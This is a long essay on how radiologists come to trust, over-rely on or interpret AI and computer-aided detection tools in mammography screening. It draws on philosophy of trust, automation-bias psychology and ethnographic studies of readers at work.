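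Even when a system has an excellent record, people can disagree about what to do with its results. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may believe the algorithm, and both are trying to keep the baby safe. Likewise, two readers can agree that a score of 60 means a certain chance of cancer and still disagree about whether that chance is high enough to recall the woman.

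### An understanding of how the system works

A reader might hope that if she understood the system, she wouldn't have to wait for a track record before trusting it. If she could see that a score of 85 came from a cluster of calcium deposits, she could judge the case for herself. Many developers offer an explanation of this kind, often a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that supposedly influenced the score most.

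Durán and Jongsma object that the explanation raises the same question of trust as the algorithm. The program that draws the heatmap is also complicated, and the reader understands it no better than the system it is meant to explain. It might leave out features that mattered. She ends up believing, without justification, that the heatmap shows how the system reached its score. To justify that belief, she would have to understand the heatmap program too, and she might need a third program to do that.

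The regress is real if only understanding can justify trust in an explanation, but tests could also justify trust in a heatmap. Engineers could cover the coloured area in a thousand images and see whether the score drops, then cover other areas of the same size and see whether it stays the same. If the heatmap passed both tests, the reader would have a reason to believe it without knowing how the program draws it, as computational reliabilism allows. This reply defends explanations, but it makes the reader's trust in them depend on someone's test results. Experiments would still have to show whether explanations help readers spot a machine's mistakes.

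Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is somewhat unclear. Their article says in one place that computational reliabilism does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability, as Véliz and colleagues noticed. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma call reliabilism a genuine alternative to transparency that doesn't require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings. This version is more consistent, and it treats transparency as one helpful indicator among several.

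Doctors often work without this kind of understanding. Durán and Jongsma point out that they take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they could not fully explain. Véliz and colleagues mention aspirin, which doctors prescribed for many years before anyone knew how it worked. But aspirin's mechanism doesn't change, so each year of use adds to the same record. When software changes, people who understand it may be able to tell which changes matter. For example, an engineer who knows that a system is sensitive to image contrast can warn a unit before it replaces its X-ray equipment, while a record can show the damage only afterwards.

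A reader can benefit from knowing how a system works without having an engineer's understanding of it. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors should at least be able to assess whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality. A reader could learn, for instance, whether the system uses earlier mammograms. If it doesn't, its low score should not reassure her about a small density that was absent three years ago, because the system has no data on the change that worries her. Knowing this does not show that the system is good, but it helps her recognise cases where its good average performance is irrelevant. Véliz and colleagues ask whether transparency might also protect doctors against complacency.

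### The word of an institution that tested it

Most readers will rely on a regulator, a screening programme or a university group that has tested the software, rather than collect their own statistics or study the software themselves. John Hardwig defended this kind of dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that a person can have good reasons for a belief because she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. No single person had the time and expertise to do all of the work, so they could only get a result by relying on work they had not checked themselves.

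In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that such beliefs depend on the character of the people who hold the evidence. They must be competent, but also honest, careful and aware of the limits of their own knowledge. Goodwill therefore still matters to a reader who works with a machine. Although software has no intention of misleading her, people designed the test, chose the cases and decided which figures to publish, and those who report the results might mislead her.

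An obvious objection to relying on the institution's word is that the reader then needs a reason to trust the institution. C. Thi Nguyen notes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that a patient who relies on her doctor also relies on the research the doctor has read, and therefore on the journal's reviewers, the statisticians whose methods the researchers used and the engineers who built their instruments. No patient knows all of these people.

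Even a sound test may be a poor guide to how well the system works in her own unit. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York differed from its reliability at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Nguyen's essay uses the example of an old climbing rope. Its safety depends on what has happened to it since it was made, so climbers learn little from knowing that the manufacturer meant well. Similarly, a screening system may have passed an honest test before its makers changed the software or the unit bought new X-ray machines.

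The reader can answer part of this objection without tracing every link in the chain. She can ask the institution how many cancers its test included and whether anyone followed the women long enough to count interval cancers. She can also ask which version it tested, at what threshold, on whose mammograms, and who paid for the study. A test on 69 cancers could barely distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 90%, and a test that counted only cancers found at screening would have overstated the machine's sensitivity, as in the 92% example. The answers would give her the kind of evidence Fricker asks for, which is evidence about this source on this subject.

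She still has to believe the answers, but institutions, unlike machines, can make commitments. Several philosophers whom Nguyen discusses hold that to trust someone is to count on them to do what they have undertaken to do. A regulator or a screening programme can undertake to report failures, and others can hold it to this. If it conceals a failure, readers have good reason to feel betrayed.

### No cause for doubt

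The last reader says only that the system has never given her any reason to doubt it. Coliva argues that all trust begins this way, though this may sound like the weakest of the four answers. She takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein asked what grounds he had for trusting physics textbooks and answered that he had no grounds for not trusting them. He knew roughly how such books are produced, but not enough to establish that they are reliable.

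Coliva calls this unquestioning reliance hinge trust. The name comes from Wittgenstein, who compared certain propositions, such as that the earth has existed for a very long time, to the hinges on which a door turns. Inquirers have to hold these propositions fixed to make progress. To learn a language or a method of testing, a person must already trust some teachers, some objects and her own senses. Only then can she ask whether any of them is reliable. Carusi's implicit trust is similar, but Coliva's claim covers trust in general, including trust in artefacts.

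Her account of trust doesn't require goodwill. Someone may trust a spouse because of the spouse's goodwill or a colleague because of a promise, but she treats these as additions to a more basic attitude that a person can also have towards a map or a car. A reader can therefore trust a machine, in the full sense of the word, even though it has no goodwill, but this lack of goodwill doesn't protect the reader from trusting it too much.

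Perhaps the strongest objection to treating the absence of doubt as a reason for trust is that it is nearly worthless as evidence in screening. A lack of complaints counts in favour of a system only if a bad system would have caused some. A climber soon finds out about a bad rope, but when a machine misses the same cancer as the reader, the two agree, and their agreement is no more informative than agreement between two human readers. The reader should therefore expect a year without cause for doubt from a mediocre machine almost as much as from a good one.

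Coliva replies in two ways to the general charge that trusting by default is gullible. She says that people are gullible only if they culpably ignore signs that something is untrustworthy. She also accepts that default trust is sometimes unwise. Parents hiring a babysitter for a one-year-old may have no reason to distrust a candidate, but they do well to start from a neutral position and check her references before trusting her. The same goes for patients whose experts disagree.

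The babysitter comparison suits a new reading system well, and anyone who accepts it grants most of what a reductionist would ask for in screening. It falls short in two respects. The parents will probably notice quite soon if the babysitter is bad at her job, while the reader may not notice a bad system for years, so she has to keep checking it even after she has begun to trust it. Coliva also says that the parents' reasons for caution are prudential: they concern what is at stake, not whether the babysitter is reliable. The reader has evidence as well, because she knows that every reading system misses some cancers and that some of these will not come to light before the next screen.

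Coliva also holds that trust of the basic kind involves no risk, only dependence on the world around us. This may be plausible for trust that the earth exists, but not for trust in a reading system, because a woman may be harmed if the reader's trust is misplaced. Hinge trust therefore explains why the demand for reasons has to stop somewhere, but gives no good argument for trusting the machine without reasons.

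Her account is more helpful on when to start doubting. Someone whose eyesight fails in good light has reason to distrust it, but a failure in a dark room is little evidence about her eyes. A reader can apply the same rule to a machine. If it fails to mark a tumour on a blurred image, or on an image of a woman whom the radiographer could not position properly, it has failed in abnormal conditions. If it gives a low score to an obvious mass on a sharp image, that one case is a reason to stop and ask what is wrong, long before the reader has 69 cancers to count.

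### Trust as putting reliability out of mind

The philosophers discussed so far mostly ask what would justify trust, but Nguyen asks what trust is, and his answer changes what one should want from a reader. In the sense that interests him, to trust something is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. A person who trusts something is disposed both to accept what it delivers and to dismiss questions about whether to accept it. Strong evidence can still make her reconsider, but minor doubts no longer do.

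This kind of trust can follow from good reasons. A novice climber may know that modern ropes hardly ever break and still worry about hers halfway up a wall. Climbers overcome this by letting themselves fall repeatedly until being caught becomes boring. They had good reasons to trust the rope from the start, but they trust it only once they stop going over those reasons. Nguyen thinks that beings with limited attention need to trust in this way, because nobody could climb, or do much else, while questioning everything.

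A reader's first months with an AI system might go the same way. At first she examines every low score critically, but after several thousand uneventful cases she glances at the score and moves on. Nguyen's example of a calendar app resembles the case of the missing prompt. When the app shows no alert, he takes that to mean he has nowhere to be.

A reader can therefore trust a machine in this sense while sincerely saying that it makes mistakes. Nguyen imagines a psychologist who studies the failures of human memory and readily admits that her own is fallible. She still trusts it as long as she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast or her next appointment. Similarly, a reader might know the machine's published miss rate and never ask whether a low score on a particular mammogram is one of the misses.

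Nguyen disagrees with the philosophers who think that only people can betray us. Someone whose memory fails may feel betrayed by it, though memory has no goodwill and made no promise. In his account, trust makes something part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like the failure of a part of ourselves. Critics could say that betrayal is only a metaphor here, but the account is useful for screening either way because it shows what the reader gives up. She works faster when she accepts the machine's output without examining it, but she then accepts its errors too.

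A programme that keeps a human reader to catch the machine's mistakes therefore has a reason to discourage this sort of trust, even in a very good machine. The reader could instead rely on the machine without trusting it. Nguyen quotes similar advice from a running manual about wooden bridges and stiles, which runners often have to use but should approach by slowing down for a few strides and holding on to something if they can. But this takes attention, and a reader who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year cannot slow down for each one.

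### What a reader can find out and what takes a programme

A single reader is well placed to find reasons to doubt the machine. She sees individual images, so she can notice when it has failed to mark an obvious mass or keeps marking the same harmless fold of skin. She can also learn what data it uses and what its makers designed it for, and question the institution that tested it. This helps her decide when to disregard the machine's output, but very little of it shows how often the machine misses cancers that she would miss too.

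A programme can collect that evidence because it sees more cancers. At the rate in the example, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would see 600 with cancer. It would reach 69 in about six weeks, though the missed cancers would still take years to surface. If it has kept old mammograms and linked them to later diagnoses, it can avoid the wait by running the machine on the earlier images of women who have since been diagnosed with interval cancers. It can repeat this test for each new version of the software.

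The programme's larger number of cases matters even more for particular kinds of cancer. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the machine's sensitivity is 80% or 90% for a type that makes up a tenth of all cancers. She would see three such cancers a year and need 23 years to find out, while the programme would see 60 a year and need about 14 months.

Tests on stored images measure only how the machine performs alone. A programme has to compare readers with and without the machine to learn how working with it changes them. To learn whether the additional cancers it finds needed treatment, the programme has to run a randomised trial, if Véliz and colleagues are right. A reader can take part in such studies but can't run them on her own.

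She has the same difficulty judging her own skill. Durán and Jongsma want doctors who work with AI to stay aware of their experience and of any decline in their skills, so that they don't over-rely on the system. But if a reader's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% after she began using a machine, she would have to detect the drop from only the same 30 cancers a year.

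## Psychological models of trust and over-reliance

A reader may have a good reason to trust a system but trust it for some other reason, perhaps because a friend at another hospital likes it. Psychologists study what raises and lowers people's trust in machines, and how that trust affects their attention. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, where people often learn of a failure quite soon. In screening, readers may not learn of a failure for years, which changes what several of the findings imply.

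### How trust forms

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) combined research on trust between people with research on trust in machines. Ingram's *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) describes their model as among the most influential in the field. In the model, a mammogram reader's beliefs about a machine shape her trust, her trust helps shape her intention to rely on it, and circumstances determine whether she does. For example, she might intend to go through the machine's prompts but run out of time.

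A mammogram reader can form her trust in the system by analysis, for example by working out from the published miss rate how many cancers it will overlook in a year. This takes effort, and Lee and See think that theories of rational choice overstate how much people analyse. She can also go by analogy and treat the system as one of a kind she already has a view of, because a regulator approved it or colleagues speak well of it. Hearsay can have a powerful effect. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this slowing.

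Lee and See give feeling the largest role in trust, and think it influences analysis more than analysis influences it. They cite gambling experiments in which healthy people showed a bodily stress response to risky choices, and began to avoid them, before they recognised that the choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who could still reason well but whose emotions were impaired, did much worse. But the gamblers felt each loss at once. A reader who misses a cancer feels nothing at the time, while every false prompt briefly irritates her. If feeling does govern trust, her trust in a tool will respond far more to its false alarms than to its misses.

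A mammogram reader's trust in a machine can rest on information about its performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the machine has done, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers made it for and whether she is using it for that. A reader who takes the absence of a CAD prompt as a sign that the patient is healthy may misunderstand the tool's purpose even if she is right about its performance.

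Muir and Moray, whose work Lee and See review, found that operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it. Psychologists had expected trust in a machine to develop in the reverse order, as it does in couples, who come to find each other predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in each other. A mammogram reader on her first day with an AI system is in a similar position to those operators, since she has the maker's description of it but no experience of her own.

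### How well trust can fit a machine

Suppose a system finds 95% of the cancers that show up as calcium clusters and 75% of those that show up as distortions. If the two kinds are equally common, it finds 85% overall. Lee and See's terms describe different ways a reader's trust can fail to match this system's performance.

If a system finds 85% of cancers, a mammogram reader's trust in it is well calibrated when she expects it to find 85%. If she expects 95%, she trusts it too much. Resolution is how much her trust changes when the system's ability changes. If the screening unit switches to a system that finds 65% of cancers and her expectation falls only from 85% to 80%, her trust has poor resolution.

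Specificity concerns whether a reader's trust varies between parts of the machine's work and between occasions. Her trust lacks functional specificity if she expects the system to find 85% of clusters and 85% of distortions when 85% is only the average of two different rates. It lacks temporal specificity if she trusts the system as much on a blurred image as on a sharp one, or as much after a software update as before.

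These definitions are clear, but they assume that trust and reliability can be measured on the same scale. Experimenters usually ask people to rate their trust on a questionnaire, and a rating of five out of seven can't be compared with a sensitivity of 85%. Experimenters can therefore show that trust moved in the right direction when a machine got worse, but rarely that it moved far enough. Over-reliance is easier to measure because they can count how often people followed wrong output.

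Lee and See suggest that designers could help people calibrate their trust by showing them more about a machine's performance, process and purpose. Ingram tried something similar with an image classifier, showing participants how confident the system was and, in a later experiment, heatmaps of what had influenced it. His results were inconclusive, although participants who saw the heatmaps reported understanding the system's decisions better. This is weak evidence of better calibration, since people can feel they understand a system without being any better at telling when it is wrong.

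### A loop that can carry trust away from the truth

In Lee and See's model, trust affects whether a person relies on a machine, and relying on it shows her how it performs, which changes her trust. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. Of two readers with slightly different first impressions of a tool, one may begin using it and come to trust it, while the other ignores it and never learns how well it works.

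How much a reader can learn about a machine without relying on it depends on what the machine does. She can ignore a tool's prompts when making decisions and still notice whether the prompts fall in sensible places. But if a triage system selects which examinations get a second reading, she can see how it performs only by relying on it, and even then she may never hear about the cancers in the examinations it rated as low risk.

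Some of the best evidence on how quickly trust changes comes from experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control to an automatic controller. When the controller developed a fault, trust declined over time, and it recovered gradually after a repair. Lee and See report that a simple differential equation can describe these changes. An equation built on this idea accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the controller. For a mammogram reader, one could write it as

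dT/dt = (A − T) ÷ τ

T is the sensitivity she expects of the machine, A is the sensitivity it appears to have, and τ is a time constant that measures how slowly her trust adjusts. If T₀ is her expectation at the start, her trust after time t is

T = A − (A − T₀) × e^(−t/τ)

In the earlier example, the machine found 80% of cancers but appeared to find 92%, because the only misses the reader heard about were those somebody else had caught. Suppose she starts out correctly expecting 80%, and τ is six months. Her estimate rises to about 88% after six months and almost 92% after two years, so experience makes it less accurate. Learning faster would only bring her to the wrong estimate sooner, because the machine's real sensitivity does not appear in the equation.

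This is an illustration, since operators in the original experiments could observe the faults. But it shows why the loop can't correct trust when errors stay hidden. Lee and See note that people may monitor a highly trusted machine less often and so keep trusting it more despite occasional faults.

In screening, the loop may also lead a reader to trust her tool too little when it marks something and too much when it marks nothing. People's trust tends to reflect the worst behaviour they have seen from a machine, and a reader sees far more false prompts than misses.

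Whether a screening reader relies on an automated aid depends on her self-confidence as well as her trust in the aid. Operators tend to take over when their self-confidence is high and their trust in the machine is low. Lee and See mention an experiment in which the automation was based on participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet they were more confident in themselves than in the automation. A screening reader also learns of her own misses late, so her self-confidence may be as badly calibrated as her trust.

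### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers found complacency mainly in people who had to watch a machine while doing something else. Participants in one study caught almost all the failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed many more when they also had other work and the machine was highly reliable. Lee and See report the same result with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. Giving people manual control for ten minutes made them substantially better at detecting later failures.

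Research on automation bias grew out of work on decision aids, beginning with pilots in simulated flights. It developed separately from research on complacency until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), argued that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. A person who trusts a machine may stop looking at the underlying information, or may look at it without taking it in properly. If nothing goes wrong, she has less reason to attend to it next time. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

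Errors of omission and commission are the usual signs of automation bias. A reader commits an error of omission if she fails to act on a cancer because the tool gave no prompt. She commits an error of commission if she follows a wrong prompt despite better evidence, such as an earlier mammogram on which the same spot looks identical. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use different terms in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, attributing the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and that of missing advice to complacency. Errors of commission also occur with current AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

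*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants did a simulated aviation task with an automated aid. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. Many participants followed the aid even when those instruments contradicted it.

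Those participants made a clear mistake because they had a source they knew to be right, which a mammogram reader lacks. If a tool contradicts her faint impression of a shadow, deferring to it may be the better policy, even though it will sometimes lead her into error. Researchers can identify wrong decisions afterwards, but a wrong decision does not by itself show that the reader weighed the evidence badly.

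Alberdi and colleagues also doubt that complacency explains most errors of omission. A reader might search less of the image because she expects the tool to find what she overlooks. But she might also do so because explaining away the tool's many false prompts used up her time, in which case she isn't relying on it at all. Or she might search just as thoroughly but demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman when there is no prompt. She might then put off deciding about an uncertain shadow until the prompts appear, when without the tool she would have recalled the woman. In their work on mammography, the researchers found that such effects could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the tool.

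A trusting nature does not necessarily make people complacent monitors. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures when the machine's reliability was constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they say this needs more research.

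### When checking less is reasonable

Calling a reader complacent implies that she should have checked more. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that the word blames operators for problems that often lie in the machine. He also argued that people who monitor a reliable machine only occasionally may be doing the best they can, since checking takes effort and failures are rare. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who similarly think that operators under a heavy workload knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save attention for other tasks.

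The argument needs a standard for how much checking is enough. Suppose the machine has given a woman a low score and the reader is deciding whether to take an extra look. The look is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the woman has a cancer the machine has missed, q is the chance that looking will find it, L is the harm that finding it prevents, and c is the cost of looking.

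In an invented example, 110 of 10,000 women have cancer, as in the Dutch figures. The machine gives low scores to 90% of the healthy women and to every woman whose cancer it misses. An extra look takes one minute per woman and finds half of the missed cancers.

| Machine's sensitivity | Missed cancers | Women with low scores | Extra looks per cancer found | Reader's time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
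| 80% | 22 | 8,923 | 811 | 14 hours |
| 90% | 11 | 8,912 | 1,620 | 27 hours |
| 99% | 1.1 | 8,902 | 16,186 | 270 hours |

Many people would think finding a cancer worth 27 hours of a reader's time. They might hesitate at 270 hours, especially since extra looks also produce false alarms. If one look in 200 led to an unnecessary recall, readers would recall about 81 healthy women for each cancer they found that the 99% machine had missed. Moray is therefore right in principle that a more reliable machine should be checked less. But the case for checking the machines in the first two rows is still quite strong.

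The reader also has to know how reliable the machine is. If she believes the 80% machine is a 92% one, as in the earlier example, she will estimate that finding a cancer takes 34 hours of extra looking when it takes 14. She may then check too little, even though she has reasoned correctly from everything she has seen. She would be complacent by the standard of the machine's true failure rate, but it would be unfair to blame her.

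A further difficulty is that checking takes a minute of the reader's time, while the woman being screened bears most of the harm of a missed cancer. A level of checking that suits a reader with a full list of cases may be too low for the women she screens. Whoever sets the standard has to decide whether to count the reader's time, the harm to the women, or both.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared people's monitoring in a flight simulation with an optimal strategy by assigning a penalty to how they divided their attention. Unlike in the simple calculation above, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than the optimum, at least at first. This is some evidence that complacency is more than a sensible way to save effort,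 but that conclusion depends on which penalties the model includes.

### Why rare cancers are easy to miss

Reliable machines create another problem, because their errors are rare and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

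*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in breast screening. Over nine months, 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without were slipped into a hospital's ordinary work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. Rarity is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap, since the session was a test rather than daily work, but the result fits the laboratory finding. A likely explanation is that readers raise their threshold for recall when cancer is rare, without necessarily becoming worse at telling cancer from normal tissue.

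A machine can make cancer rarer among the cases that a reader is supposed to check. In the example above, about one woman in 91 has cancer, but among women to whom the 90% machine gives a low score, one in 810 does. If this makes an extra look find only a quarter of the missed cancers instead of half, the time per cancer found rises from 27 hours to 54. So a reliable machine makes checking less necessary and may also make each check less effective. The exact figures are uncertain, because the experiments did not use scores and cancer was not this rare in them.

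### Whether people expect machines to be perfect

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect and stop using it when it errs, even where it would help. This expectation, called the perfect automation schema, would explain why someone might forgive a colleague's mistake but abandon a machine that made the same one. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) repeats that people who know nothing about a machine's performance commonly assume it is perfect.

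*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) tested it in an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task. Each participant received advice from one supporter, described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect in the first phase, included failures in the second and was perfect again in the third. The researchers measured how much participants said they trusted the supporter, how far they acted on its advice and how reliable they thought it was.

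Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and they judged the supporters' reliability in the same order. Trust rose with good advice, fell after the failures and recovered in the last phase. Participants were about as forgiving of the AI as of either human. If they had expected machines to be perfect, they should have trusted the AI most at the start and forgiven its failures least.

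The comparison with a novice is especially useful. Earlier researchers reached conflicting results about whether people trust machines or humans more, perhaps partly because participants imagined humans with different levels of expertise. An AI that looks good compared with a beginner can look poor compared with a consultant.

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (2022) also found no perfect automation schema when people assigned loans with help from a human or a machine, so the researchers then tested an X-ray task and a simulated chemical plant. People trusted human support more in all three settings. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use that term for a pattern in which people trust AI less than humans but lose and regain trust similarly after a failure. Lee and See had already described an experiment in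 which some operators delegated work to an automatic controller, while others used the same controller but believed it was a person. Trust fell quickly in both groups when performance declined.

Some evidence points the other way. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a study in which both radiologists and less specialised physicians rated AI advice more highly than advice from a human expert. However, they were rating the advice itself, and a physician can rate a piece of advice highly without trusting its source in general. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a "machine heuristic", a tendency some people have to see automation as safer and more trustworthy than humans.

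Patients may also be less forgiving than Rieger's participants. Two studies in the 2025 review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found that patients think a human can learn from a mistake but an AI cannot, which makes their trust in AI harder to restore. No direct replication of Rieger's experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Until one does, its finding of equal forgiveness is best treated as provisional, since an experiment can miss a real difference. The claim that people generally start out believing machines are perfect looks weak, at least when the alternative is a human expert.

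If radiologists share this preference, a unit that replaces an expert second reader with AI should expect some under-reliance at first. But readers with little trust in the AI may still follow it when it is wrong. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), expert screeners followed an aid more than novices did, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not. The experts' stated trust in the aid had no measurable connection with how closely they followed it.

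## Observation of readers at work with computer prompts

The baggage-screening experiment suggests that a trust questionnaire is a poor way to find out what readers do when a prompt appears on a mammogram. From the 1990s onwards, British ethnographers watched readers directly as they used prompting tools. They found that readers cared a great deal about what a prompt "meant". Readers tried to work out why the tool had placed the prompt there, and they interpreted it according to the reason they inferred.

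### How the researchers watched

*Computer-Aided Mammography* (Hartswood and Procter, 1999) describes six months of fieldwork at two Scottish and four English screening centres. The centres had agreed to take part in trials of PROMAM, a prompting tool that a team in Edinburgh was developing, so they were not a representative sample. The researchers spent two months at one centre and a week at each of the others, and asked readers to explain their reasoning whenever they found something interesting. They also studied readers using PROMAM, which printed its prompts on a sheet of paper.

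The group later observed a commercial tool, the R2 ImageChecker, during a British clinical trial and in everyday screening. These observations took about a month in total, according to *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005). The researchers filmed readers and went through the recordings in detail. Readers thought aloud as they worked and afterwards discussed the cases they had found difficult, especially those that had taken a long time.

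Thinking aloud lets an observer follow reasoning that is normally silent, but a reader who would otherwise have passed over a prompt without comment may explain it because someone is listening. The recordings are therefore better evidence of the kinds of explanation readers give than of how often they explain prompts when alone.

An observer can see some of the readers' work without commentary. Slack and colleagues describe readers holding a magnifying glass over calcium deposits, taking the film of a dense breast to a separate light box, and covering part of one film with another to concentrate on the rest. When readers saw on one view something suspicious, they measured with their fingers or a pen. They also found the same feature more suspicious in some parts of the breast than in others.

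### Repairing a prompt

In conversation, people repair a misunderstanding by rephrasing what they said until the other person follows. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003), in *‘Repairing’ the Machine*, borrowed the term for what readers do with prompts. They argued that the reader has to work out what a prompted spot on the film is, and interpret the prompt in a way she could defend to a colleague, because the prompt alone does not establish whether the spot is a lesion or something else.

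In one case, the tool had placed a whole row of markers on a mammogram. The reader identified what lay under them and concluded that "they're all on innocent things". In another, the tool had marked what the reader took for an artefact, a trace on the film that did not come from the breast. He said that he had seen this before and that "it's often along the edge of the film". The first reader explained the markers by what was in the breast, while the second also relied on what he knew of how the tool usually behaved.

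Other prompts fell on composite shadows, which are shadows formed by overlapping layers of normal tissue. A reader could dismiss such a shadow if she could "pick it apart" into its layers. Sometimes repair failed, and readers said they did not know why the tool had marked a spot.

Hartswood and Procter report that a reader might go through 50 to 150 mammograms in a session. At about two prompts per case, she would have about 200 prompts to explain in a session of 100, and on average only about one of the women would have cancer. She therefore gets a lot of practice at explaining prompts away, but her explanations can be wrong. When Alberdi and colleagues compared readers' decisions with known outcomes, they found that some of the prompts readers had dismissed as false were on cancers.

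### A claim with grounds and a claim without

A human colleague can spare the next reader some of this work. When the first reader wrote "new" beside a spot on the British screening form, he was saying that it deserved attention and giving a reason, which the second reader could check against the earlier films. Her reply about hormones gave a reason to disagree.

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes a claim and its grounds as a pair, of which the prompting tool supplied only the claim. A prompt meant only "suspicious", and every marked spot had the same status. The reader had to supply the grounds herself, either for recall or for rejecting the prompt. To reject it, she also had to find out what it had marked.

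The first reader also chooses what to write for a colleague who knows the work. He leaves out what she will see for herself, so one word can be enough. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel noticed something similar in the files of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. Most of them seemed to lack important information, but staff who knew the patients, their colleagues and the clinic's procedures could read them easily. The prompting tool did not leave out what its reader would see anyway. Procter and colleagues conclude that it created extra work and could not have replaced a first reader.

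The amount of explanation in a report can itself be informative. For *Trust, Professional Vision and Diagnostic Work*, Rouncefield, Procter and Tolmie (2022) interviewed pathologists, who examine tissue for cancer, about digital images and AI. One said that trainees describe every feature in their reports, while he left most of this out in straightforward cases. He included his reasoning when a decision had been hard, partly to show how sure he was. A modern AI score grades the suspicion, which a plain prompt did not, but a reader cannot tell from a score of 60 whether to look at the shape of a mass or at a change since the last screen.

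A colleague and software differ much less when neither finds anything. Hartswood and Procter observed that some readers waited until they reached a case they wanted to recall, then marked all the preceding cases as normal in a batch. Such a "normal" gives the second reader no grounds to check. Human notes therefore protect better against a mistaken suspicion than against a cancer that the first reader overlooked.

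### Why readers need accounts

Procter and colleagues call an explanation that makes someone's conduct intelligible to others an account, and they distinguish formal, situated and natural accounts.

A formal account, such as the minutes of a meeting or a completed screening form in a woman's records, is meant to make sense outside the situation that produced it. A situated account is fitted to a particular person and moment. If a reader asks a colleague why he wants to recall a woman, the colleague can point to the film, see that the reader hasn't followed, and try again. People also give situated accounts unasked, when they expect to be misunderstood or while they are doing what they are explaining. Natural accountability needs no explanation, because everyone competent can see what is going on. For example, no radiologist would ask why a colleague has put a magnifying glass over a cluster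 of calcium deposits.

The categories overlap. The screening form is a formal record that managers or lawyers may consult years later, but the first reader writes it with the second reader in mind. Procter and colleagues also found overlap in team meetings about breast cancer treatment, where radiologists and pathologists present written findings and anyone with relevant knowledge can ask for clarification.

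"Trust and mistrust in automated and distributed expert systems" matches these categories to the explanations developers offer. A system's accuracy in testing resembles a formal account because it describes the system in general. A heatmap for one mammogram is closer to a situated account, although the software cannot detect that the reader has misunderstood it. The paper suggests that offering several explanations, for readers to choose from and combine as the case required, would go some way towards natural accountability.

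The paper argues that readers need such accounts because they must answer for their decisions to colleagues, the clinic and the screening programme, and perhaps to a court or the woman screened. They need professional reasons to do this. A reader who acts on the software's output must either get those reasons from the software or supply them herself. In the observed cases, readers supplied the reasons themselves and were answerable for them even when the prompt had started their train of thought.

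The argument relies on the premise that "the system gave it a high score" is not a professional reason. The observed readers did not treat it as one, but norms about reasons can change. Doctors act on a blood test without knowing why the analyser produced that figure, because the profession has agreed what the figure means. A screening programme could adopt a similar rule for AI scores, such as further tests for every woman above a certain score. A reader could then justify a recall by citing the rule, but she would still need more than the score to explain overruling it.

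### The machine's biography

The reader who had seen marks along the film edge before was drawing on what the researchers call the tool's biography. Readers came to believe they knew which features the tool would mark. They often said they had expected a particular prompt, and sometimes dismissed it because they had already judged the feature benign. Alberdi and colleagues stress that these readers still took the prompts seriously.

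In discussions after the trial, readers praised the tool for being consistent and for drawing their attention to subtle signs. They complained that its many false prompts distracted them and that it missed features they thought obvious.

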